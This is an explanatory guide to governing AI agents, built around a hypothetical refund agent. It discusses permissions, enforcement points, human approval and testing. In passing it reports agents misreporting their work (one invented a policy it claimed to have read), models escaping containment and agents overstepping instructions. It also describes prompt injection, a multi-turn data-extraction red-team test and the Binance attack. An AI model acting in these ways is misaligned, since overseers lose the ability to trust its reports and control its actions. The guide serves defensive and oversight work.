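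| Serious errors | Average time between them | Expected monthly result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 requests | 50 months | $48,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 (the retailer's guess) | 10 months | $40,000 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 2 months | $0 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 month | −$50,000 |

If the true rate of serious errors is five times the guess, the retailer gains nothing from the agent. A fivefold rise in ordinary errors would also eliminate the gain, but the retailer would see 1,000 errors a month instead of 200 and could react within days. At one serious error per 40,000 requests, the first month would have a 61% chance of passing without any. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the retailer would need about six months of requests, or 120,000, without a serious error. If the supplier changed the model in the fourth month, much of that evidence would no longer apply.

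The calculation behind that confidence also treats errors as independent, but a faulty update that mixed up customer records could cause dozens of serious errors in one weekend.

Buying a stronger model may help less than the retailer hopes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that greater capability does not automatically make an agent more reliable, and notes that safety-critical fields set target probabilities for catastrophic failures. The retailer could also set a target, which should be well below its break-even rate of one serious error in 40,000 requests.

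For some harms, no estimate of the average is good enough. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that if a harm is irreversible and could exceed what the company is willing to bear, detecting and undoing errors cannot be sufficient. The company must prevent the action, either by withholding permission or by routing it through a separate system that is not an agent. For example, if the retailer can't bear a $100,000 loss from the refund agent's emails, ordinary software should send a fixed message to the address on the order. Customers would get stiffer emails, but the retailer would depend much less on a number it doesn't know.

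IMDA accepts that some risk will always remain and leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable. An organisation that finds the risk too high may still be able to go ahead with a narrower project. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes advice from the six cybersecurity agencies to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. The retailer could start with order lookups and draft replies, though it would save less than $3 a request.

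### When fixed rules are better

The expected $40,000 comes to $2 per request. If a web form with fixed rules could handle the same requests and save more than $2 on each after subtracting the cost of its own errors, the retailer should choose the form.

Fixed rules suit tasks with inputs in a standard format and a policy that can be written as a complete set of conditions. For many refunds, ordinary software can check that the order exists, the return period is still open and the price is below a limit, then credit the original card. It will sometimes get unusual cases wrong, but it will treat the same case the same way every time, so staff can find and correct the faulty rule.

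An agent is more useful when a customer writes three rambling paragraphs, gives the wrong order number and mentions the cracked kettle only at the end. Even then, the retailer can combine a model with fixed rules, as IMDA says most companies' agents already do. The model can read the message and fill in the form, and the rules can decide whether to pay and which card to credit.

For repetitive tasks, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies including the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends considering other solutions that may carry less risk, such as eliminating low-value processes. For example, a retailer whose kettles keep arriving cracked should probably try stronger boxes before deploying an agent.

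## Limiting what the agent can reach and do

Once the retailer has decided what its refund agent may do, it needs technical limits that stop the agent from doing anything else. The order in which it builds them matters, because it can't set permissions for an agent it doesn't know about, and a spending limit is hard to enforce if several agents share a password and nobody can tell which one spent the money.

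### A register of agents and their owners

A company's first step is to build a central register of every agent it runs, what each may do and who is accountable for it. IMDA recommends one partly to prevent "agent sprawl", in which teams create agents faster than anyone can track them. The register also helps the company find and remove identities it no longer needs.

Each agent needs its own identity that other systems can verify. Typically, the software around the model signs each request with a secret key, and the receiving system checks the signature. If three agents share a key, the company can't tell from the log which one paid a refund, and it can't cut off one without cutting off all three. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that never change or that several agents share. An attacker with a stolen key can act as the agent,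 and the log will look normal.

The agencies also recommend denying access to any agent or key missing from the register, and regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running. An agent that a team builds without telling anyone then won't be able to open the order database. The rule won't stop an employee from pasting customer records into a public chatbot, because that requires no agent identity.

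IMDA would let a company tie an agent's identity to a department, a human user or a supervising agent. A named person is the better choice, because the company may need to reach someone outside working hours. The retailer might name its head of customer service.

Existing identity systems suit agents poorly. IMDA notes that most assume a single individual with fixed permissions, whereas one agent may act for many people with different rights or start other agents. Large suppliers now sell partial remedies. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) lists agent identity services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and argues that companies still need a way to make these products work together. A company that buys from all three could easily end up with three separate registers.

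### Permissions that expire

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The six agencies give two examples of agents with too much access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

The time limit on access is easier to overlook. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, and use a hypothetical procurement agent to show why. A company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, and uses that access to alter contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

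An agent's permissions should also never exceed those of the person authorising it. Otherwise people can use the agent to do things they are not allowed to do themselves, a problem security specialists call the "confused deputy". In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches can write to any file on the company's devices. An insider from outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, because its own permissions allow this and nothing checks whether the insider's do.

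For the refund agent, the rule is most useful when the retailer applies it to customers, who may see only their own orders. The retailer could therefore issue a credential at the start of each conversation that opens only that customer's orders and expires when the conversation ends. If the agent then looked up the wrong customer ID, it would get an error message instead of a stranger's address. This could prevent many of the serious errors without improving the model. The retailer must know who the customer is, so this works well for customers who have logged in and badly for those who just email an order number.

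### Tools, spending and separate environments

The next limit is a list of the tools the agent may call, with everything else blocked. The agencies recommend listing approved versions as well as names, because attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble real ones. They also report that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The refund agent's list would contain order lookup, refunds, record updates and a tool that accepts only an order number and sends the fixed email.

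Checking a tool's name is not enough if the agent can misuse the tool by changing the details of a command. IMDA gives an example from CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent. A developer may have permitted a command that downloads documentation, and a later command can begin the same way but also write an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can then ask for fresh approval, even though the command matches the pattern the developer permitted.

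Spending and rate limits reduce the damage from faults nobody foresaw. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. According to IMDA, the human resources director issues a credential before each run that is valid only for that month. It lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware outside the agent blocks any action beyond those limits. The cap would stop a salary with an extra zero, but by itself it would not stop two employees from receiving each other's pay, because the total would be the same.

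The refund agent's spending limit would have the same weakness. The agent handles about 670 requests a day, so if every one led to a $50 refund, it would pay out about $33,000. If the agent got stuck in a loop and paid ten times as many refunds as usual, a daily cap of $40,000 would stop it within about three hours. But if a faulty update sent the usual number of $50 refunds to the wrong people all weekend, the daily total would never reach the cap.

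Risky work also belongs in a separate environment. IMDA recommends this particularly for agents that run code, which should have little access to the network or to company data. The six agencies describe an attacker who compromises the scheduling component of a customer-support agent. Because the company has separated its systems poorly, the attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies also advise keeping logs where agents can't write to them.

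Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, separates its agents by whom they talk to. Its 26 internal agents share as much company information as possible, while Howard, which answers questions from outsiders, has its own memory and a restricted set of data. The internal agents select that data, however, so the separation depends partly on how well they do so.

### One refund through the enforcement point

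An enforcement point applies these limits. It is a program between the agent and its tools that checks every call before it goes through. In the retailer's system, the enforcement point, not the agent, holds the password to the payment service. If the agent also had it, a fault or hijacking could let the agent bypass the checks.

In the cracked kettle example, suppose the agent may pay up to $100 without approval. The model produces a request to refund $50 on a particular order to a particular card. The surrounding software signs the request and sends it to the enforcement point.

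The enforcement point first checks the signature against the register, confirms that the credential has not expired, and identifies the customer for whom the agent is acting. It then reads the requested tool, order, amount and card. Next it applies the retailer's rules, using facts from the order database. It should not take these facts from the model's request, because a model that has confused two orders may supply the wrong price along with the wrong amount.

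The database shows that this customer paid $50 for the kettle with this card, and that nobody has refunded it yet. The enforcement point allows the refund and records the request, the rules it applied and the result. Other requests would turn out differently:

| Request | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $50 for the kettle, to the original card | The request meets every rule | Allow |
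| $50 for the kettle, to another card | Refunds go only to the card used to pay | Deny |
| A second $50 for the same kettle | Refunds on an order may not exceed its price | Deny |
| $180 for a coffee machine | Refunds above $100 need approval | Escalate to a person |
| $50 for a kettle that the customer falsely says is cracked | The request meets every rule | Allow |

As the last row shows, the enforcement point can check whether a refund is permitted but not whether the kettle is cracked. It also has nothing to check when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, because the agent then makes no payment request. It would therefore prevent only some of the agent's ordinary errors.

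The enforcement point has to check every call when it is made. In the agencies' support-agent scenario, the agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked at start-up, so an attacker can use functions that should need a new check every time. The retailer also has to decide what happens when a check is impossible. IMDA recommends denying the action by default if, for example, the approval system fails or no policy covers a new type of action, so the retailer should hold refunds while the order database is down.

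### Why an instruction in the prompt is weaker

The retailer could instead write "only refund the original card" in the agent's instructions. That takes a minute and often works, but the model processes the instruction along with everything else it reads and isn't guaranteed to follow it. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, safety reminders reduced unsafe tool calls without eliminating them. IMDA warns that models may bypass or "forget" such instructions, and that different users tend to write them differently. A rule in the enforcement point gives the same result however the model arrived at its request.

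The difference matters most when someone attacks the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content such as a customer's message or a web page. The model may follow them because it can't reliably distinguish them from its operator's instructions.

Filters for suspicious text help, but the six agencies expect input controls to reduce such risks only partially. If a customer's message causes the model to attempt a refund to a different card, the enforcement point will still block the refund.

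System limits can fail too. In tests during 2026, some models got past restrictions meant to contain them. Before relying on a limit, a company should therefore test it by attempting the actions it is meant to block. The company should also use several limits that don't all fail in the same way.

Some rules are hard to write as code because no simple check can establish whether a reply is rude or a photograph shows a crack. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can work best for risks like these, and advises adding monitoring or human review wherever a limit is unreliable. The retailer could have a second model check replies for rudeness, without letting either model influence which card receives the money.

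Before using a prompt, developers can also check for other options. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires and found that it sometimes used expired documents. According to IMDA, the developers labelled each document with its version and expiry date and arranged for the agent to draw only on current ones, so they did not have to rely on a prompt telling it to ignore the rest.

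### Agents bought from suppliers

A deployer can put all these limits around an agent it builds itself, but it often knows much less about how a bought agent works. According to IMDA, it may be hard to find out what information the agent relies on, what it infers from conversations, and how it stores and uses data. The supplier may also change any of this without the deployer noticing.

IMDA advises asking suppliers for an identity for each agent, keys with narrow permissions, and logs of tool calls and data access. If a supplier can't provide them, the deployer should consider another product, build its own, or keep the agent away from sensitive data. A contract can oblige the supplier to protect the data, but it doesn't give the deployer a record of what the agent did.

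MSD takes a simpler approach and, by default, keeps each supplier's agent inside that supplier's own products. MSD reasons that each supplier has tested its agent on its own platform, while nobody may have thoroughly tested how the agent behaves on another company's platform. The standards for connecting such systems are also immature.

This is a sensible default for a company with many suppliers, because MSD doesn't have to understand every agent in detail before limiting the damage it can do elsewhere. It doesn't protect the data already inside the supplier's platform, which for a sales or personnel system may be some of the company's most sensitive. It also rules out tasks that need two systems. If the retailer's refund agent came from the supplier of its customer-service software, strict containment would prevent it from paying refunds. The retailer could make one exception by letting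 the agent send refund requests to the retailer's own enforcement point, without direct access to the payment service.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In its initial report, Binance (2026) listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. The FBI has blamed North Korea.

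The attack began months earlier, in June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding tool was tricked into installing a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance replaced his computer and credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and who his colleagues were. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and persuaded him to run malicious code on a company computer as part of an interview.

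According to Markovic (2026), in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*, on 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to compromise two more engineers. One of them, whom they had targeted in June, had a token on his computer that let him deploy software. On the day of the theft, the attackers used his credentials to log in to the other engineer's computer, deployed a malicious program, and reached the internal service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets.

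In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the hack. He says the other steps, including the use of an "over-broad deployment permission", were familiar and needed no AI.

Binance is keeping some technical details confidential, so it is uncertain how much the tool contributed, and the case is weak evidence about how dangerous AI tools are in general. But it shows that a company has to plan for an attacker who controls an employee's computer and can use any AI tool the employee can. If the tool has wider access than the employee, the attacker gets that access too.

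The stronger evidence concerns the deployment token and the signing service. A token that expired after each job would have been less useful to steal. The attackers made their transfers outside Binance's normal withdrawal process, so checks built into that process could not stop them. Suspending withdrawals didn't stop all the transfers either, because the attackers had used the signing service to give their own program lasting rights over a wallet, which Binance had to revoke separately. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, almost four hours after the first ones Binance reported.

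Binance has since rebuilt or replaced the affected systems and tightened its controls on devices. It also decommissioned the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). Replacing credentials is necessary after a theft, but Binance had already done that for one of these engineers in June. If the new credentials grant as much access as the old ones and are kept in the same place, an attacker can steal that access again.

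### What tight limits cost

Refunding only the original card costs almost nothing, because it inconveniences only the few customers who have since closed that account. Other limits are expensive. Suppose 10% of refund requests exceed the $100 limit and a person has to handle each one, which loses the retailer its $3 saving. That is 2,000 requests and $6,000 a month. If the agent would get 1% of those wrong, a perfect reviewer would catch only 20 errors a month, so the limit would save money only if the average error cost more than $300. The retailer might do better with a higher limit, unless it also wants the protection against fraud or a faulty update.

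Least privilege can also prevent an agent from doing useful things nobody planned. Stability Solutions gives its internal agents wide access so that they can, for example, warn engineers planning an upgrade about a marketing campaign scheduled for the same time. An agent that could see only engineering files would miss the conflict. The six agencies advise against ever granting broad or unrestricted access, which would rule out much of this access. Neither IMDA's account of Stability nor the agencies' guidance measures what the company gains or risks.

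Slow approval can also lead staff to stop asking for permission. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, describes a report by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations still used approval procedures designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams went ahead without it. One executive compared the result to "shadow IT", software that employees use without the IT department's knowledge, but at ten times the scale.

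AWS sells tools for running and controlling agents, and interviews can't measure how often this happens or how much harm it does. The mechanism is still plausible, because an employee who can't get an approved agent can open a public chatbot in another browser tab, where none of the company's limits apply.

The delays described in the AWS interviews came from the approval process, so loosening the technical limits might not shorten them. A company that already had a register, standard permissions and an enforcement point could approve a read-only agent in a day and reserve the long review for agents that move money. IMDA also recommends a clear way to request more access. If the refund agent's owner needs a new tool for the Christmas returns, she should know whom to ask and when to expect an answer, and the extra permission should expire in January.

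## Making human approval work

An enforcement point can make an agent wait for a person to approve a doubtful refund, but this approval checkpoint helps only if the person notices what is wrong with the refund. In experiments, people at such checkpoints often approve actions they should refuse, so a company should use them sparingly and measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Where checkpoints belong

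IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also recommends checkpoints for unusual behaviour, such as when a delivery agent picks a route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

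Taken literally, the rule on irreversible actions would send nearly all of the refund agent's work to a person, because the agent makes payments and sends emails all day. Most agents take irreversible actions far less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about a million tool calls by agents built on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to a model that assessed each call separately. A typical coding agent could stop before every irreversible action without annoying anyone much, but the retailer has to select which of its agent's irreversible actions need approval.

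If a company raises its approval limit from $100 to $200 and 5% of requests exceed the new limit, people would review that 5%. The company could also require approval for unusual cases, such as a customer's third refund in a week or an email containing an address that isn't on the order. Ordinary software can detect both of these cases.

### What the reviewer should see

Many approval requests give the reviewer almost nothing to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For instance, a request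 to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

By default, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. It also asks before contacting the network or running a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. Approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project or command, unless a later command looks suspicious. Companies can relax these settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems.

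CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, a dense line of database code comes with an explanation that the command will create a compressed backup, that the system will ask for a password and that the original database will not change. IMDA doesn't report how often CodeBuddy's users catch a bad command.

An explanation written by the agent can also mislead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second model reviews the agent's actions without seeing the agent's messages, so those messages can't sway it toward a bad decision. A person who reads only the agent's summary lacks that protection.

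For a $240 refund, the retailer's software should therefore take the price, the card and the customer's earlier refunds from its own database and show them beside the customer's message, along with the rule that triggered the review. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. If one customer requests five $240 refunds in a month, each may look fine to a reviewer who sees only that one.

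### How often people approve what they should refuse

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests; an earlier company article put the figure at 93%. Most requests are harmless, so these rates alone don't show that users are careless.

In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers take part in a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

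Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automatic review the default, and the testers' own code was not at risk. Both are reasons to expect a company's own staff to do better. But about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had little reason to be tired, so shorter shifts would fix only a small part of the problem.

People also give agents more control as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but users most often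 interrupted to supply missing context or a correction, so the figures don't show that experienced users stop harmful actions.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

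Besides fatigue, human approval can be undermined by automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

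Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts changed a correct assessment to a wrong one on AI advice in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. Time pressure made their errors larger but not more frequent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the automation bias rate was 9.0% among people at the US Military Academy and 3.9% among the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

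These percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because the radiologists' figures cover only wrong suggestions, while the 7% covers all the assessments made with AI advice. The results may also differ because the pathologists and the participants in the military study gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. An approval request normally shows the proposed action from the start. For its largest refunds, the retailer could hide the agent's amount until the reviewer has entered one.

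### Every request, exceptions or a sample

A company can have people approve everything, approve only the exceptions, or check a sample afterwards. If a review takes the retailer three minutes and costs $3, it costs as much as the agent saves on a request.

| | Approve every request | Approve refunds above $200 | Check a random 400 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests reviewed a month** | 20,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
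| **Hours a month** | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| **Cost a month** | $60,000 | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| **What it can catch** | Any error, before it does harm | Wrong large refunds, before the agent pays them | A rise in the error rate, after some harm |
| **What it misses** | Whatever reviewers overlook | Almost everything in the other 95% of requests | Most individual errors |

Approving every request would take about six full-time employees and use up everything the agent saves. Even if they caught every error, the retailer would be no better off than without the agent.

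Requiring human approval only for large refunds keeps the review workload manageable, but a refund's size has nothing to do with whether the agent's email discloses another customer's data. If the agent writes its own emails and serious errors are spread evenly across requests, 95% of those errors will occur in requests that nobody reviews.

The next table shows the residual risk for different levels of reviewer performance. Without review, the expected cost is $10,000 a month for ordinary errors and the same for serious ones. The second column covers both kinds, and the third covers only data disclosures. Reviewers can catch a disclosure only if they see the email before it goes out.

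| Share of errors reviewers catch | Expected loss from all errors, if they review every request | Expected loss from data disclosures, if they review only refunds above $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $9,500 |
| 90% | $2,000 | $9,550 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $9,750 |
| 14% | $17,200 | $9,930 |

The last row uses roughly the rate from Anthropic's experiment, which may not carry over to refunds. The third column hardly changes across the rows, so better reviewers won't solve the disclosure problem. A fixed email, or an automatic check for addresses that aren't on the order, would do far more to prevent disclosures.

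It is hard to say whether the $200 checkpoint saves money on ordinary errors. As with the $100 limit, reviewers who catch every error pay for themselves only if the average error costs more than $300. That threshold rises to $600 if they catch half the errors, and to about $2,100 if they catch 14%.

Checking a sample afterwards is too late to recall an email or stop a payment, and the sample has only a 2% chance of including any particular serious error. But checking a sample takes little work and shows trends. At the usual error rate, 400 requests should contain about four errors, so 20 would be a clear warning.

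Approval by exception can greatly reduce how often a coding agent interrupts people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do. Under manual approval, the other 720 would each have interrupted a person. Instead, a second model reviewed them and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

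When a second model reviews an agent's actions in place of a person, nobody sees the actions it wrongly approves. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewing model caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, so it missed about one in ten. Anthropic has made automatic review the default but still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily make them stricter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group, who decided only on the ten actions a model passed to them, blocked 53.9%.

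A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of these actions. The sessions were too short to reveal much about fatigue, and some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. The lesson for a company is to use "never" for actions it already knows it would refuse. If the retailer's policy is always to refuse refunds to a different card, it shouldn't ask staff to approve them.

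### Testing whether the review is real

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action, how long they take, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. Response times are the easiest to interpret. If reviewers typically approve a refund in ten seconds and a proper check takes three minutes, they are probably not opening the order. A slow response is weaker evidence of a proper check, since the reviewer may have been doing something else.

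A low rejection rate is ambiguous. If an agent proposes 1,000 large refunds a month and 1% are wrong, good reviewers should reject about ten. If they reject only two, they may be missing about eight, or the agent may have improved.

The retailer can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some, because it knows the right answer in advance. It could add wrong refunds and emails with a stranger's address to the queue, and set the enforcement point to block them even if a reviewer approves. It should tell staff that it does this. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 27% and 73%. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. To get a larger sample, the retailer could pool results across reviewers and months, then compare the start of a shift with the end.

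For high-risk actions, IMDA also suggests that reviewers write down their reasons before they approve or reject. The retailer shouldn't ask for reasons only when someone refuses. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures they believed an AI system had taken from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. A reviewer who approves a $900 refund should therefore have to write something like "photo shows broken screen, first claim this year". Refusing should take one click and send the case to a colleague. Someone should also read a sample of the reasons, because people soon learn to paste in the same sentence.

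### Someone to blame

Critics argue that human approval mainly gives a company someone to blame. The log names the reviewer, so when a refund goes wrong, the company can blame an employee who had ten seconds to decide based on a one-line request. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of overseeing agents falls almost entirely on users, who have hardly any of the tools they need, and that long use of automation erodes the skills oversight depends on. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, argue that unaided review can't keep up with the variety of agents' actions and becomes "ceremonial".

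This is a fair description of approving all 20,000 requests. The usual reply is that approval works when reviewers get few decisions and have the time and authority to refuse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this case by imagining two safeguards for the same coding agent. With one, a reviewer gets five requests and reads each carefully, while with the other, a reviewer gets hundreds and approves the malicious one. Anthropic's data provides some evidence for this, as users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught.

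Yan's results and the testers' poor start in Anthropic's experiment suggest that a short queue isn't enough. Reviewers also need to know the work and be free to say no, which the EU AI Act will require for high-risk agents. The retailer's 1,000 large refunds come to about 50 per working day. Three experienced refund clerks could share them, each spending under an hour a day, with no speed target and no need for a manager's permission to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills. The clerks could keep up their skills by handling some refunds without the agent.

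If the clerks still miss most of the planted errors, the retailer should stop counting the checkpoint as a control. It could then have the clerks decide large refunds without the agent.

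## Testing, audit and the decision to launch

Before the refund agent handles a real customer's money, the retailer needs to know whether the agent does its job and whether the limits and reviewers around it work. Tests can settle much of this, but they can't easily show that a very rare error is as rare as the retailer hopes. Someone therefore has to approve the launch on incomplete evidence, and the retailer should decide in advance who that is.

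### What to test

IMDA suggests testing whether an agent completes its task, follows company policy, calls its tools correctly and copes with errors. For the refund agent, the tests might include these:

| What to test | Test case | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | A customer reports a cracked $50 kettle | The payment records show one refund of $50, and the order record agrees |
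| Policy | A customer asks for a $240 refund | The agent waits for a clerk's approval |
| Tool calls | A customer mentions two orders but wants a refund on one | The payment request contains the right order number |
| Errors | The payment service fails halfway through | The customer hears about the delay, and nobody gets paid twice |

Testers should check each step an agent takes as well as its final reply, because the reply may misdescribe those steps. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an agent that got an error when it tried to open a company's data-sharing policy. The agent said it had read the policy, then made one up and followed it.

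That agent was part of a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The institutes gave three models routine office and customer-service tasks, including refund requests, with no attacker. Each institute ran each of 11 scenarios ten times per model, because an agent can handle the same request differently each time. The best model met every data-safety condition in 57% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's.

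These models are old by late 2026 standards, so the percentages matter less than the gap between them. Both institutes used the same models and scenarios, but different software around the models. So the retailer should test the whole agent it plans to launch, with its own tools and instructions, and not rely on someone else's score for the same model.

A weak agent can also look safe because it never gets far enough to do harm. In Korea's runs, 82% of the safety conditions for the smallest model never applied because the model had failed at an earlier step. The retailer should count runs in which the agent failed before sending the email separately from runs in which it sent the email without leaking an address.

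People can't mark every result when there are thousands of runs, so the institutes had another model judge the runs and asked people to check 10% of them. In both countries, the people disagreed with the model on 18% of the safety scores they checked. The model sometimes counted it as a leak when an agent had only opened sensitive data. Simple software is more dependable for the checks it can do, such as whether an email contains an address that isn't on the order.

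### Trying to get data out

City Developments, a Singapore property group, has an internal agent that answers managers' questions about its business. Each manager may see only certain kinds of data. Before launch, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether the agent kept to those limits, using seven user accounts across four business domains, including property and finance.

IMDA reports that the testers logged in with restricted accounts, held ordinary conversations and gradually introduced indirect questions about data the account wasn't allowed to see. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers compared the answers with those an authorised account received, so they could recognise a leaked figure. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see if it would correct the errors.

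The agent generally resisted direct attacks, and in a fresh session it also refused an indirect request for restricted data. But it complied when the testers made the same request after several turns of legitimate conversation. Neither the long conversation nor the indirect wording was enough alone, so testing them separately would have missed the failure.

City Developments closed the gap, and Knovel confirmed this in a second round of tests. Those tests also revealed a new fault, with the agent now refusing to explain how it had reached its answers. After any fix, a company should therefore repeat all its tests, including those the agent passed before. The project took about 50 hours of City Developments' time and 240 hours of Knovel's.

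The retailer could run a similar test by logging in as one customer, chatting about that customer's kettle and then asking about a neighbour's order. In City Developments' system, a supervising agent checked each user's access rights, but a long conversation can influence an agent. A credential that opens only one customer's orders doesn't have this weakness.

A small team of testers will also miss attacks that a crowd would find. In a public contest in spring 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave as agents and succeeded about 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI models for safety. In a newer contest, held in November 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Even at a 0.3% success rate, someone who tries 1,000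 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

### Realistic tests that can't escape

Computer-use agents, which click and type on a screen as a person would, are harder to test because they can use almost anything the screen shows them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes a four-month trial of such agents that Google and three Singapore government agencies began in August 2025. The agents checked government websites for faults, tested chatbots for safety and helped people apply for social assistance.

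For the website checks, the testers planted faults, and the agent found the inactive pages, filler text and mismatched web addresses. For the chatbot tests, they used prompts modelled on real attacks and let the agent work on real chatbots. The agent handled the different languages and formats well. It had trouble copying long replies accurately because it read them from screenshots, a problem that a test with only short replies would have missed.

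In the social-assistance trial, the testers gave the agent some personal details that an application needed and some that it didn't. According to IMDA, the agent included unnecessary details in a significant number of cases. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes considered them relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it was given. The developers could then write more specific instructions, although IMDA warns elsewhere that a model's stated reasoning may not explain what it actually did.

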